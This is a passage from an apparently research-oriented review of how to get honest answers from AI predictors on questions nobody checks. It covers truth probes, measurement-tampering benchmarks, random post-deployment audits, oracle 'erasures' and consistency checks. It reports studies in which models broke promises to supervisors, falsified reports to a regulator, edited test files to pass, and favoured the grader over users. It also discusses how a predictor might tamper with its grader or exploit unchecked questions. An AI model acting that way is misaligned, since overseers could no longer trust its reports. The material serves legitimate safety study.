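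A separate detector, which flags unusual internal activity without trying to read the truth, picked out Bob's hard questions with a score of up to 0.95. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many more detectors. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

Probes have had a similar history. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and transferred well between several kinds of factual statement, but they missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on every kind of example did well on all of them. The model therefore seems to contain a general signal for truth, but finding it took labeled examples from each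 domain, which developers lack for unchecked questions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes also transferred poorly to harder factual tasks, however the researchers phrased the prompt.

A probe can also pass ordinary tests by detecting something that usually accompanies truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested earlier probes on cases that separate whether a statement is true from whether the model is doing what it was told. Most of the probes had scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on an easier test, but nearly all scored below 0.5 on these cases, meaning they ranked the false statement above the true one more often than not.

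In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a closer copy of the vault story. In their main dataset, a short computer program puts a diamond in a vault, runs commands from a robber and a protector, and takes three measurements, such as whether the printed contents of the vault include the word "Diamond". The training set had 5,000 simple programs whose measurements were always right and 20,000 harder ones. In a tenth of the harder programs, all three measurements indicated that the diamond was there when it was gone. The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to extract from it whether the diamond was really there.

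Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond dataset. One trained a probe on programs whose measurements contradicted each other, since a contradiction suggests that something interfered. On a more realistic dataset, where the task is to tell whether code is correct or merely passes its tests, no technique made real progress over the baselines. On a third dataset, of invented stories about AI systems with profit targets, some baselines did worse than guessing because the patterns they had learned from the trusted examples tended to give wrong answers on the others.

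### Training for honesty in one place and testing it in another

More recent work tries to change what a model reports. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models that learned to admit their factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives. The researchers had put those objectives in the prompt, however, and caution that objectives acquired in training may behave differently. OpenAI has trained models to add a confession after the main answer, with a reward for honesty that doesn't depend on how well the answer scored. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), these confessions missed little of the misbehavior. Separating the two rewards removes one reason to lie, but something still has to score the confession, so a model could in principle learn which confessions the grader accepts as honest.

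*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that fine-tunes a model only on labels it generates itself, chosen to be consistent with one another. This worked as well as training on correct labels for checking mathematical solutions, spotting common misconceptions and judging how helpful an answer is.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that such test sets were too easy. In many of them, truth is the most prominent feature, the training examples are balanced, and every question has a definite answer that the model can give. For each property, they built datasets that lack it, and used them to test both unsupervised methods and training on easy questions. No technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining techniques helped only partly.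 The challenge where truth is not the most prominent feature is the most relevant here, because an evaluation simulator's answers can be just as coherent as honest ones.

Evaluation-conditioned training, which tells the model how good its evaluator is, has also been tested on a small scale. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was given a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and had to judge whether the answer was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, with s between 0.5 and 1.5. A label in the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time the label was set to 0%, which described a stricter evaluator than any in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports that the model wrongly agreed at a rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, and that its accuracy was 73.8%, compared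 with 51.5%. Six of the nine training runs learned to use the labels, and the other three remained as sycophantic as the original model.

This test is easier than it looks, because the honest answer already earned a higher reward whenever s was below 1. The model had therefore seen many labeled cases in which a stricter evaluator rewarded the truth, and it only had to continue the pattern. The paper's other experiment is harder, because none of its training examples were neutral. The researchers trained a Llama model on political writing with labels such as "strong progressive", then asked it for "unbiased" text. Its text was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The rate was 82.0% for the original model, before any training on the biased data, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

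### When the grader and the users want different things

In most of these studies, the researchers created the conflict between truth and reward themselves. Whether large-scale commercial training teaches a model to follow its grader is a separate question, which is hard to test as long as the grader rewards what users want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI avoided this problem by changing what the model believed about its grader. They mainly studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3, using four versions saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

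The method starts with a made-up world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. A language model writes thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, internal memos and training manuals. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they give both copies ordinary programming tasks and check which quotation marks each one uses. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer and never show a model acting on those preferences, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. The researchers avoid stating the preferences in the prompt, although that would be simpler, because a capable model might recognize the test and do what it thinks the testers want to see.

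An earlier design gave the model only one party's preference, and it failed for an instructive reason. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership would surely endorse European law, and adopted the style. By setting two parties against each other, the researchers removed that way out. For a style f, the grader G and some other party D, they compute

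R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of programs written in style f. A model that ignores both parties gets about 0, and a model that always follows the grader gets 1.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurement identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version that should have favored users leaned slightly toward the grader. They plausibly attribute this to weak training of that version and a lean toward the grader in the original model. Still, this result makes changes in the measurement easier to trust than its absolute level.

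Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 clearly sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and European law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other parties. This is evidence against the idea that later versions merely learned the documents better, which should have widened every gap. The increase was not uniform, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

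The researchers then replaced quotation marks with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then can finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
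| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promises more often than the early version did under either belief, so a developer who tested it under those conditions would have judged it the more honest version.

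Rewarding a model for cheating has a similar effect. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research had written their tampering examples by hand, but Redwood has since trained two models that tamper on their own, having learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. In the gpt-oss-120b version, the average gap in favor of the grader on one style of code rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and in a version of Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

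All the evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if it found nothing in a new model, the cause could be either the model or the documents. The experiment shows whom a model follows when it believes a grader has a preference, but for unchecked questions we would also need to know what it does when it believes nobody is grading.

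### Why the results differ

The results that favor truth mostly come from fairly light training on a model that already represented the right answer, with wrong labels that followed no simple rule the model could learn instead. In the experiments where models learned the grader's answer, the grader's preferences were easy to predict, and the model had often been rewarded for satisfying them over a long period. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. The comparison between o3 versions comes closest, because the tests stayed the same while the amount of reinforcement learning grew. "Favoring truth" also means different things in different studies. The quirky models kept the truth in their internal activity but gave Bob false answers.

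In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers had to know the truth to score the answers, a limit that better design can't remove. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not use questions that human experts can't answer, because they would have had no way to measure progress. They and others instead treat some known answers as if they were unknown, but it is hard to avoid using those answers entirely. Roger and colleagues used the true labels to choose which techniques to feature, and in one experiment Mallen and colleagues used them to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true".

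Success on questions with known answers is evidence about unchecked questions only if the two kinds are similar in relevant ways, such as how the model represents the answer and how far the question is from its training. Kordi and colleagues' results suggest that distance matters a great deal. But their difficulty score depends on knowing which models answered correctly, so it can't be calculated for a question without a known answer. Failure is easier to generalize from, because a method that fails on known answers can't be relied on in general. The test of reward-seeking partly avoids the problem because it needs only a record of which side the model took, not the true answers. But Højmark and colleagues could check the test directly only on models whose loyalties they had set themselves.

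## Checking a random sample of predictions after deployment

In those experiments, the researchers chose in advance which questions to score, so a model could in principle treat those questions differently from the rest. Christiano proposed choosing at random after the system has answered, which he calls counterfactual oversight. *Human in counterfactual loop* introduces the idea with an autonomous system that flips a biased coin whenever it needs a person's judgment. The system consults someone only if the coin comes up heads, which happens with a small probability, say 0.001%. Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say.

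For a predictor that answers questions, the method works like this:

1. Someone asks a question, x.
2. The predictor answers with a probability, p, and the system stores it.
3. The system makes a random draw that selects the question with probability c, say 1%.
4. If the draw selects the question, people find out the true answer, y. The system computes the loss, (p − y)², and adjusts the predictor's parameters.
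5. Otherwise nobody looks up the answer, and the predictor learns nothing from the question.

Training therefore continues for as long as the predictor is in use, which is called online learning. This remedies distribution shift, because the checked questions always come from the current mix. If users start asking about the weather in a hotter country, some of the checks will soon be about that country. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents the method as a stricter form of existing practice, since developers can already keep labeling data after release. Christiano's version is stricter because any question may become a training example, and the questions to check are drawn after the predictor has answered.

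### Why the draw comes last

Let Z be 1 if the draw selects a question and 0 if it doesn't. If the predictor can't foresee the draw, and checking doesn't change the answer, then

P(x, p, y | Z = 1) = P(x, p, y | Z = 0)

Checked and unchecked cases then differ only by luck, and the predictor's expected loss is the same on both.

Suppose 5% of the snippets submitted to the system that judges computer code have bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. About 5% of the snippets in the random sample will have such bugs too, and an evaluation simulator will get them wrong. To keep a perfect record, it would have to be right on the very snippets that are about to be drawn. It also can't look for signs that a snippet will be checked, because nobody knows yet whether it will be.

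All of this assumes that the check reveals the real answer. If the engineer checks the selected snippets with the same quick look as before, the evaluation simulator passes every time, however many snippets are sampled. Sampling does help indirectly, because an engineer who reviews one snippet in a hundred can spend far longer on it. Christiano counts this extra time among the method's advantages. But even careful checkers make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if nobody knows how reliable the human labels are, one label per answer is generally not enough to determine a model's accuracy. If a checker disagrees with 4% of the answers, for example, either the model or the checker could be wrong.

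The checkers also have to determine the answer to every sampled question. If they dropped questions whose answers they couldn't find on time, as Han and colleagues' training loop did, the sample would represent only the questions whose answers are easy to find.

### Hiding the checked answers

Random checks alone don't solve the problem of self-affecting forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, addressed this for oracles, which are AI systems that do nothing except answer questions. In a small, random share of cases, which they call erasures, nobody sees the oracle's answer. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome and scores it. In every other case the oracle receives zero reward, and people read its answer after the system has shut it down. The reward is

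R = I_E × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a proper scoring rule (here a higher score is better), and I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. Only erasures can earn anything, so the oracle does best by answering E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that nobody reads can't make itself come true. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design with two copies of the world, one actual and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

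Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number i earned 26 − i. If investors saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. For example, if a company would have earned 6 with the prediction hidden, and the network predicted 6, publishing the prediction raised its profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it had learned, as intended, what profits would be if nobody read the forecast. An investor who took a published prediction as a forecast of actual profits would have underestimated them by about 23%.

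The design doesn't need a reward. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) gives a plain sequence predictor a special marker whenever an erasure occurs, and always asks for its best prediction given that marker. Comparing its predictions with and without the marker estimates how much publication changes the outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) restricts erasures to the model that the system uses for planning. Users then lose no answers, but the design relies on that model being right about what happens when nobody reads them.

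Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that Christiano and Armstrong had described the same method. An "erasure" just means that the draw has picked the current episode (one question and its scoring) for training. Dai's version has four ingredients, though Dai counts the second as part of the first:

- Supervised training: a simple, secure program measures the distance between the prediction and the recorded answer.
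- Independent labels: the prediction stays locked away until the answer is on record, so it can't influence the answer.
- Online learning: the oracle never stops learning.
- Random selection: the oracle can't tell which episodes will count.

The people who find the answer may still read the question, as long as they don't see the oracle's prediction.

### How much a clean sample shows

If the draw selects each answer with probability c, the chance that it misses all of k wrong answers is (1 − c)ᵏ.

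| Wrong answers | Chance that all escape, 1% checked | Chance that all escape, 0.1% checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 3,000 | less than one in a trillion | 0.05 |

Auditors usually have found no errors and want to know how many there could be. If the true error rate is r, the chance of 1,000 clean checks is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. So 1,000 clean checks rule out higher rates at 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.3%, a million answers would still contain about 3,000 errors. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered a given side effect.

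The two calculations are connected because a thousand checks in a million answers is a checking rate of 0.1%, and the table shows that 3,000 errors have a 5% chance of all escaping at that rate. As a rule of thumb, if an audit at checking rate c finds no errors, there could still be about 3/c wrong answers, whether the system has given a million answers or a billion. At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, that would be 300,000. He wanted the coin for a different purpose, since a sophisticated predictor might learn what it needs from very few checks, but so few checks provide little evidence about errors.

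A plain audit records only whether each answer was right. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each test by estimating how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behavior. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. This should help with failures that become gradually more likely from one query to the next, but probably not with a failure that has a single trigger if the sample contains nothing resembling it.

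### Audits that adapt

Random checks can also control how many answers people accept without review. Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, applied them to a model that labels cells in images of tissue. For each cell the model produces a set of plausible types, and if the set has at most one member, the system accepts the model's label. After the model has produced its sets for a whole batch, the system draws a tenth of the cells for a pathologist to review. For each type of cell, it then updates a level a, which determines how narrow the next sets will be:

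new a = old a + γ × Σ (α − miss)

The sum runs over the reviewed cells of that type, "miss" is 1 if the set left out the true type and 0 otherwise, α is the error rate people will tolerate, and γ is the step size. When the reviewed sets miss too often, a falls, the next sets get wider, and the system accepts fewer labels.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the miss rate on the unreviewed cells approaches α in the long run, no matter how the images change, as long as every cell type keeps appearing. In tests on pancreas, lung and ovary tissue with α at 10%, using labels from gene-expression data in place of a pathologist's, the cumulative error rate stayed below 10% while up to 70% of cells went unreviewed. But the 10% is a share of all cells, including those whose labels the system didn't accept. If it accepted labels for half of them, up to 20% of those labels could be wrong without exceeding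 the limit.

It seems wasteful to check a confident answer as often as a doubtful one. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) always audit a decision when the system's confidence is below a threshold, and otherwise audit it with a small "spot-check" probability γ. The audited cases are then no longer typical of the rest, so each error counts 1/π times, where π was its chance of being in the audit. An error found in a 1% spot check counts a hundred times, because it stands for all the similar errors that nobody looked at. The threshold moves up or down with these weighted errors. If α is now the share of errors that people are willing to let through, the actual share differs from it by at most

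(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where n is the expected total number of errors and η is the step size for the threshold. No assumption about the data or the confidence scores is necessary, although Gibbs and colleagues do assume that the auditor is always right. With γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the numerator is 110. If the system makes 11,000 errors, the share that escapes is within one percentage point of α. If it makes only 100, the bound is 1.1, which says nothing, because a share can't exceed 1. Gibbs and colleagues also offer a version for rare errors, which limits the escaped errors as a share of all decisions. That guarantee is easier to meet, since the share is small anyway when errors are rare.

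Another way to reduce the number of checks is to concentrate them on questions where candidate predictors disagree. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) check each question with a probability of about 4A(1 − A), where A is the weighted share of candidates that answer yes. An even split is checked almost every time, a 95-to-5 split about 19% of the time, and a unanimous answer hardly ever. If one candidate is clearly the best, the number of checks grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. But the guarantee compares the forecaster with the best candidate, so it doesn't cover mistakes that all the candidates share. If every candidate has picked up the engineer's mistake about leap years, they will agree on leap-year code, and the method will rarely check their answers.

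Deciding by coin flip whether to check each prediction avoids this blind spot, and it is also the best strategy in the worst case. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) works out how well a forecaster can do with a fixed number of true answers. In a later version of the result, as stated by Castro and colleagues, a forecaster that sees m answers and chooses among N candidates can be forced to make more errors than the best candidate. This worst-case excess per question is some constant times √(ln(N − 1)/m), so halving it takes four times as many checks.

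### Many small errors or one large one

Checking a random 1% of predictions will miss a single disastrous one 99 times out of 100. Even if the sample includes it, the true answer may arrive after someone has acted on the prediction. The method works much better for frequent errors that each do little harm, because the checks soon find some of them and training can correct the rest.

Christiano made this restriction explicit in *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior over a long period counts. He measures success by how far a system falls short of one that pursues the right goal throughout. Over T decisions, the total shortfall should be at most some constant times

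ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up. Suppose a bad decision costs at most a dollar, k is 100, and the system makes a million decisions. Leaving out the constant, the limit is $100,000, or ten cents per decision, and the cost per decision keeps falling as T grows. If one decision can cost ten million dollars, the same formula gives a trillion dollars, which is no protection at all. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simple, bowl-shaped loss functions. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks, but his argument there is informal.

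The same reasoning partly answers the objection that a predictor can do harm before it adapts. Random selection makes today's checked questions resemble today's unchecked ones, but today's questions may still differ from last month's. If 1% of answers are checked at random, it takes 100 answers on average to get the first check after a sudden change, and the predictor may need many checks to adjust. Dai warns that an oracle built with current methods might perform "very badly, possibly in a malign way" in the meantime. Christiano replies that the total harm done during the adjustment is small when the stakes are low. He treats catastrophes as a separate problem and does not claim to solve them this way. He adds that low-stakes situations can still be unsafe, because things can also go wrong in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

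### Tampering, other predictors and later episodes

Dai originally argued that an oracle can't cheat if its answer goes only to a secure program that computes a simple distance. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the program runs on a physical machine, which the oracle might influence. Turner wrote that making the grader hard to hack has the same weakness as locking up a dangerous system, because the system is still searching for a way out. Dai replied that storing the answer and comparing it with an independent label should at least greatly reduce the risk. Christiano added that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's parameters, doesn't optimize for hacking the grader. He thought the real question was what goal the trained model ends up with.

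Dai accepted this. He pointed out that one model might minimize the actual distance between its answer and the label, while another minimizes whatever number the grading machine produces, and that the two behave identically until there is an opportunity to tamper. He then noticed that even the first model could reduce the distance by changing the label. Developers need a model that acts as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does, and Dai called that "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Independent labels and a simple grader remove the easier ways to cheat, but they leave this problem unsolved.

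The argument for erasures also assumes that there is only one oracle. A commenter on Dai's essay imagined several groups, each running its own oracle for the stock market. When one group hides its oracle's forecast, traders still read the others. Each oracle then learns from episodes in which published forecasts moved the market, and together they may learn to make forecasts that come true because people believe them. If ten groups each hide 1% of their forecasts independently at random, then when one forecast is hidden, the chance that the other nine are hidden too is about one in 10¹⁸. If the groups shared the same random draw, all ten forecasts would be hidden together 1% of the time, but competing firms would have to agree to that. Armstrong and O'Rourke had seen a small version of this problem, and they insist that after an erasure nobody may put the question to a second oracle, since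 the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* likewise concludes that the safety of these designs depends on how several oracles interact and on exactly which hypothetical world they predict.

Hostile control of the training data is harder to deal with. An oracle learns to predict the label that will eventually be recorded. If it predicts that a hostile government or AI system will control the records by then, its best answer is whatever label that controller will write, and the controller could choose labels that make today's answers serve its ends. Dai lists this as a remaining problem for predictors in general and offers no solution. Shorter delays between answer and label would leave less time for a takeover but would rule out long-range questions.

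A predictor might also accept a worse score in one episode to get better ones later, for example by giving an answer that makes future questions easier. A commenter named Ofer described a training procedure that could produce this, which scrambles the model's parameters after every failure and leaves them alone after every success. A model that lasts under this procedure keeps succeeding, and it may do so by arranging easy episodes for itself. Dai pointed out that gradient descent works differently, because each adjustment reduces the loss on the current episode and so moves the model away from sacrificing that episode. Ofer agreed, but thought the worry might still apply to evolutionary methods, which keep the models that survive. Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to optimize each episode separately, at least roughly. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, still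 thought that training might find models with goals beyond the current episode more easily, even if nothing rewards those goals. Knowing that an algorithm optimizes each episode separately doesn't settle this, because a model can score well on every episode and still have longer-range goals.

### Questions that cannot enter the draw

Whether random checking can help with a question depends on why the question normally goes unchecked. It works best when the only obstacle is the amount of work. The editor with the 900-page manuscript can pick thirty footnotes at random and check those. The couple's retirement forecast can also be included in the draw, but the outcome will be known decades too late to correct the predictor for them. For the coast road, the family would have to let the draw decide their route on some trips. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that asking whether a medical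 treatment will work is informative only if people actually test the treatment when an erasure occurs.

Nobody can look up whether a polite guest enjoyed dinner. The chance of a check, π, is therefore zero, and the weight 1/π that Gibbs and colleagues give to each error is undefined. The equality between checked and unchecked cases held because the draw could have picked any of them, and it can't pick this one. The predictor can often detect from the wording alone that an answer can't be checked. A predictor could answer every question about footnotes correctly and answer that every dinner guest had a lovely time, whether or not they did, and its record would stay perfect even if people checked every answer that can be checked.

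## Testing predictions for consistency when no answer is available

Random checks can't settle whether the polite guest enjoyed the dinner, but the host can ask the predictor about it in more than one way. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.6 that the guest enjoyed the dinner and, when asked separately, 0.5 that the guest didn't. These add up to more than 1, so the host can tell that at least one is wrong without learning anything about the guest.

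A consistency check compares a predictor's answers to logically related questions. Three of the most common rules, for any events A and B, are:

- Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Conjunction: P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1.
- Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

If the predictor gives a 0.8 probability that the guest will like the soup and a 0.7 probability that the guest will like the dessert, its probability that the guest will like both has to be between 0.5 and 0.7. If it also gives a 0.75 probability that the guest will like the dessert given that they liked the soup, its probability for both has to be 0.6.

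### From contradiction to sure loss

In 1937, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a forecaster that breaks these rules can be made to lose money if it has to bet at its stated probabilities. Each probability serves as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The forecaster above buys a ticket on the event for 0.60 and a ticket on its negation for 0.50. It pays 1.10 in total, and exactly one ticket pays out, so it loses 0.10 whatever happens. (If the two prices added up to less than 1, an opponent would buy both tickets from the forecaster instead.) A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that, for finitely many events, a forecaster is safe from Dutch books exactly when its probabilities are coherent, meaning that they all fit a single probability distribution.

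Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this theorem to measure incoherence. They compute the largest profit an opponent can guarantee:

max over b of [ min over ω of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢ(ω) − pᵢ) ], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the opponent's stake on it (negative for a bet against), and Mᵢ(ω) is 1 if event i happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. The opponent chooses the stakes, and the minimum is the opponent's worst case over all outcomes. The formula divides by the total stake, two units in the example, so it gives 0.05 instead of 0.10. This is also the size of the smallest correction that would restore coherence, which moves the forecasts to 0.55 and 0.45, a change of 0.05 each.

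A sure loss proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% and 0.50 to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. These forecasts are inconsistent because the second event implies the first. Averaging them gives 0.45 for both. If the real probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, this improves both forecasts. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and averaging makes it wrong.

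### What the checks have found

Software engineers have long tested programs by checking whether the outputs of several runs are consistent with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed doing this for AI systems whose individual answers people can't judge. They began with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 random positions, rotating or mirroring the board moved Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). A search aimed at large contradictions found up to nine times as many.

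They then asked two language models for forecasts about events years away, and counted strong violations, those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question reworded | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can move only one way, such as sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

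Improving GPT-4's results on one consistency check did not improve its results on the others. With a prompt telling it to write out the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but violations on reworded questions rose to 17.3%.

Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities, and how inconsistent they are depends on how people ask. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 recent models the past 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events the next day. By betting at a model's probabilities, an opponent could guarantee a profit of about 0.002 per unit staked against the most coherent model, gpt-oss-120b, and about 0.2 against the least coherent. Adding a remark that the requester's phone battery was at 70% made gpt-oss-120b significantly less coherent. Asking it about all 14 events at once removed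 nearly all of the incoherence. That may help someone who wants coherent forecasts, but a tester should ask the questions separately, because a predictor given all of them together can make its probabilities consistent without predicting the stock any better.

Another check measures how a forecaster's probabilities change as it reasons. A forecaster that gives a probability of 0.7 but expects to give 0.8, on average, after thinking longer should give 0.8 already. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for this by recording a model's probabilities before and after it reasons about many questions, then fitting a line that predicts the change from the starting probability. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means the model's reasoning tends to move its probabilities further toward the answer it already favored.

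### Does consistency track accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on questions whose answers later became known. They applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Their main measure is again an opponent's guaranteed profit, but in a market with logarithmic payoffs. If a forecaster gives p to an event and q to its negation, the violation is

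−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The pair 0.6 and 0.5 scores about 0.010, and the pair 0.89 and 0.01 scores about 0.057, although both miss a total of 1 by 0.10. This makes sense because a gap of 0.10 matters much more when one of the events is supposed to be nearly impossible. Paleka and colleagues wanted a graded measure because a forecaster that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next isn't useless. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) instead records only whether a Dutch book exists, because an opponent can raise the stakes to make any sure loss as large as they like.

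These are the correlations between the size of the violations and the Brier loss, so a high number means that inconsistent forecasters were also inaccurate:

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
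| Error rate on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check did very well, but all ten checks together did only a little better than the exam, which has nothing to do with forecasting. Some checks are also easy to pass. A forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies the negation rule and never changes its answer when someone rewords the question. It fails the conditional rule, because the rule requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and it answers 0.5. That may be part of why the conditional check was more informative.

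Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rankings by coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the stock prices in training, which would affect their accuracy scores. A more basic limit is that this evidence compares models with one another, and a generally better model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. It doesn't follow that a particular model's consistent answers are its accurate ones, or that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate.

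### Training for consistency

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions, finds contradictions among its own answers, and replaces those answers with the consistent set that an opponent would bet on. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

Yuan and colleagues had more success. For each question, they generated about six related ones and had GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecast each separately and explain its reasoning. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and explanations and revise the forecasts. Its training loss gave roughly equal weight to Brier loss on questions with known outcomes, violations of the consistency rules, and distance from the original forecasts. On later questions, Brier loss fell by 9.3% and violations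 by more than 80%.

They also trained versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | Change in Brier loss | Change in negation and partition violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the consistency term | −9.7% | −52% |
| Without the explanations | −2.7% | −82% |
| No training, forecasts moved to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |

A partition is a set of events of which exactly one must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The consistency term made the forecasts more consistent, but there is no sign that it made them more accurate. The gain in accuracy came mostly from learning from outcomes with the explanations in view. Conversely, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced a model's consistency violations by 15% overall, although its negation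 consistency got worse.

This is discouraging for questions whose answers can't be checked, because the part of the training that helped most requires known outcomes. It is also a reason for caution about proposals such as Scientist AI that make consistency part of the training objective.

### Scoring respondents against one another

A different approach asks the same question of many respondents and scores each by comparison with the rest. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts, is one example. An older one is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004 for questions about people's opinions and experiences. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the whole group will answer. As Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, restate it, with its two parts weighted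 equally, a respondent who gives answer k scores

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

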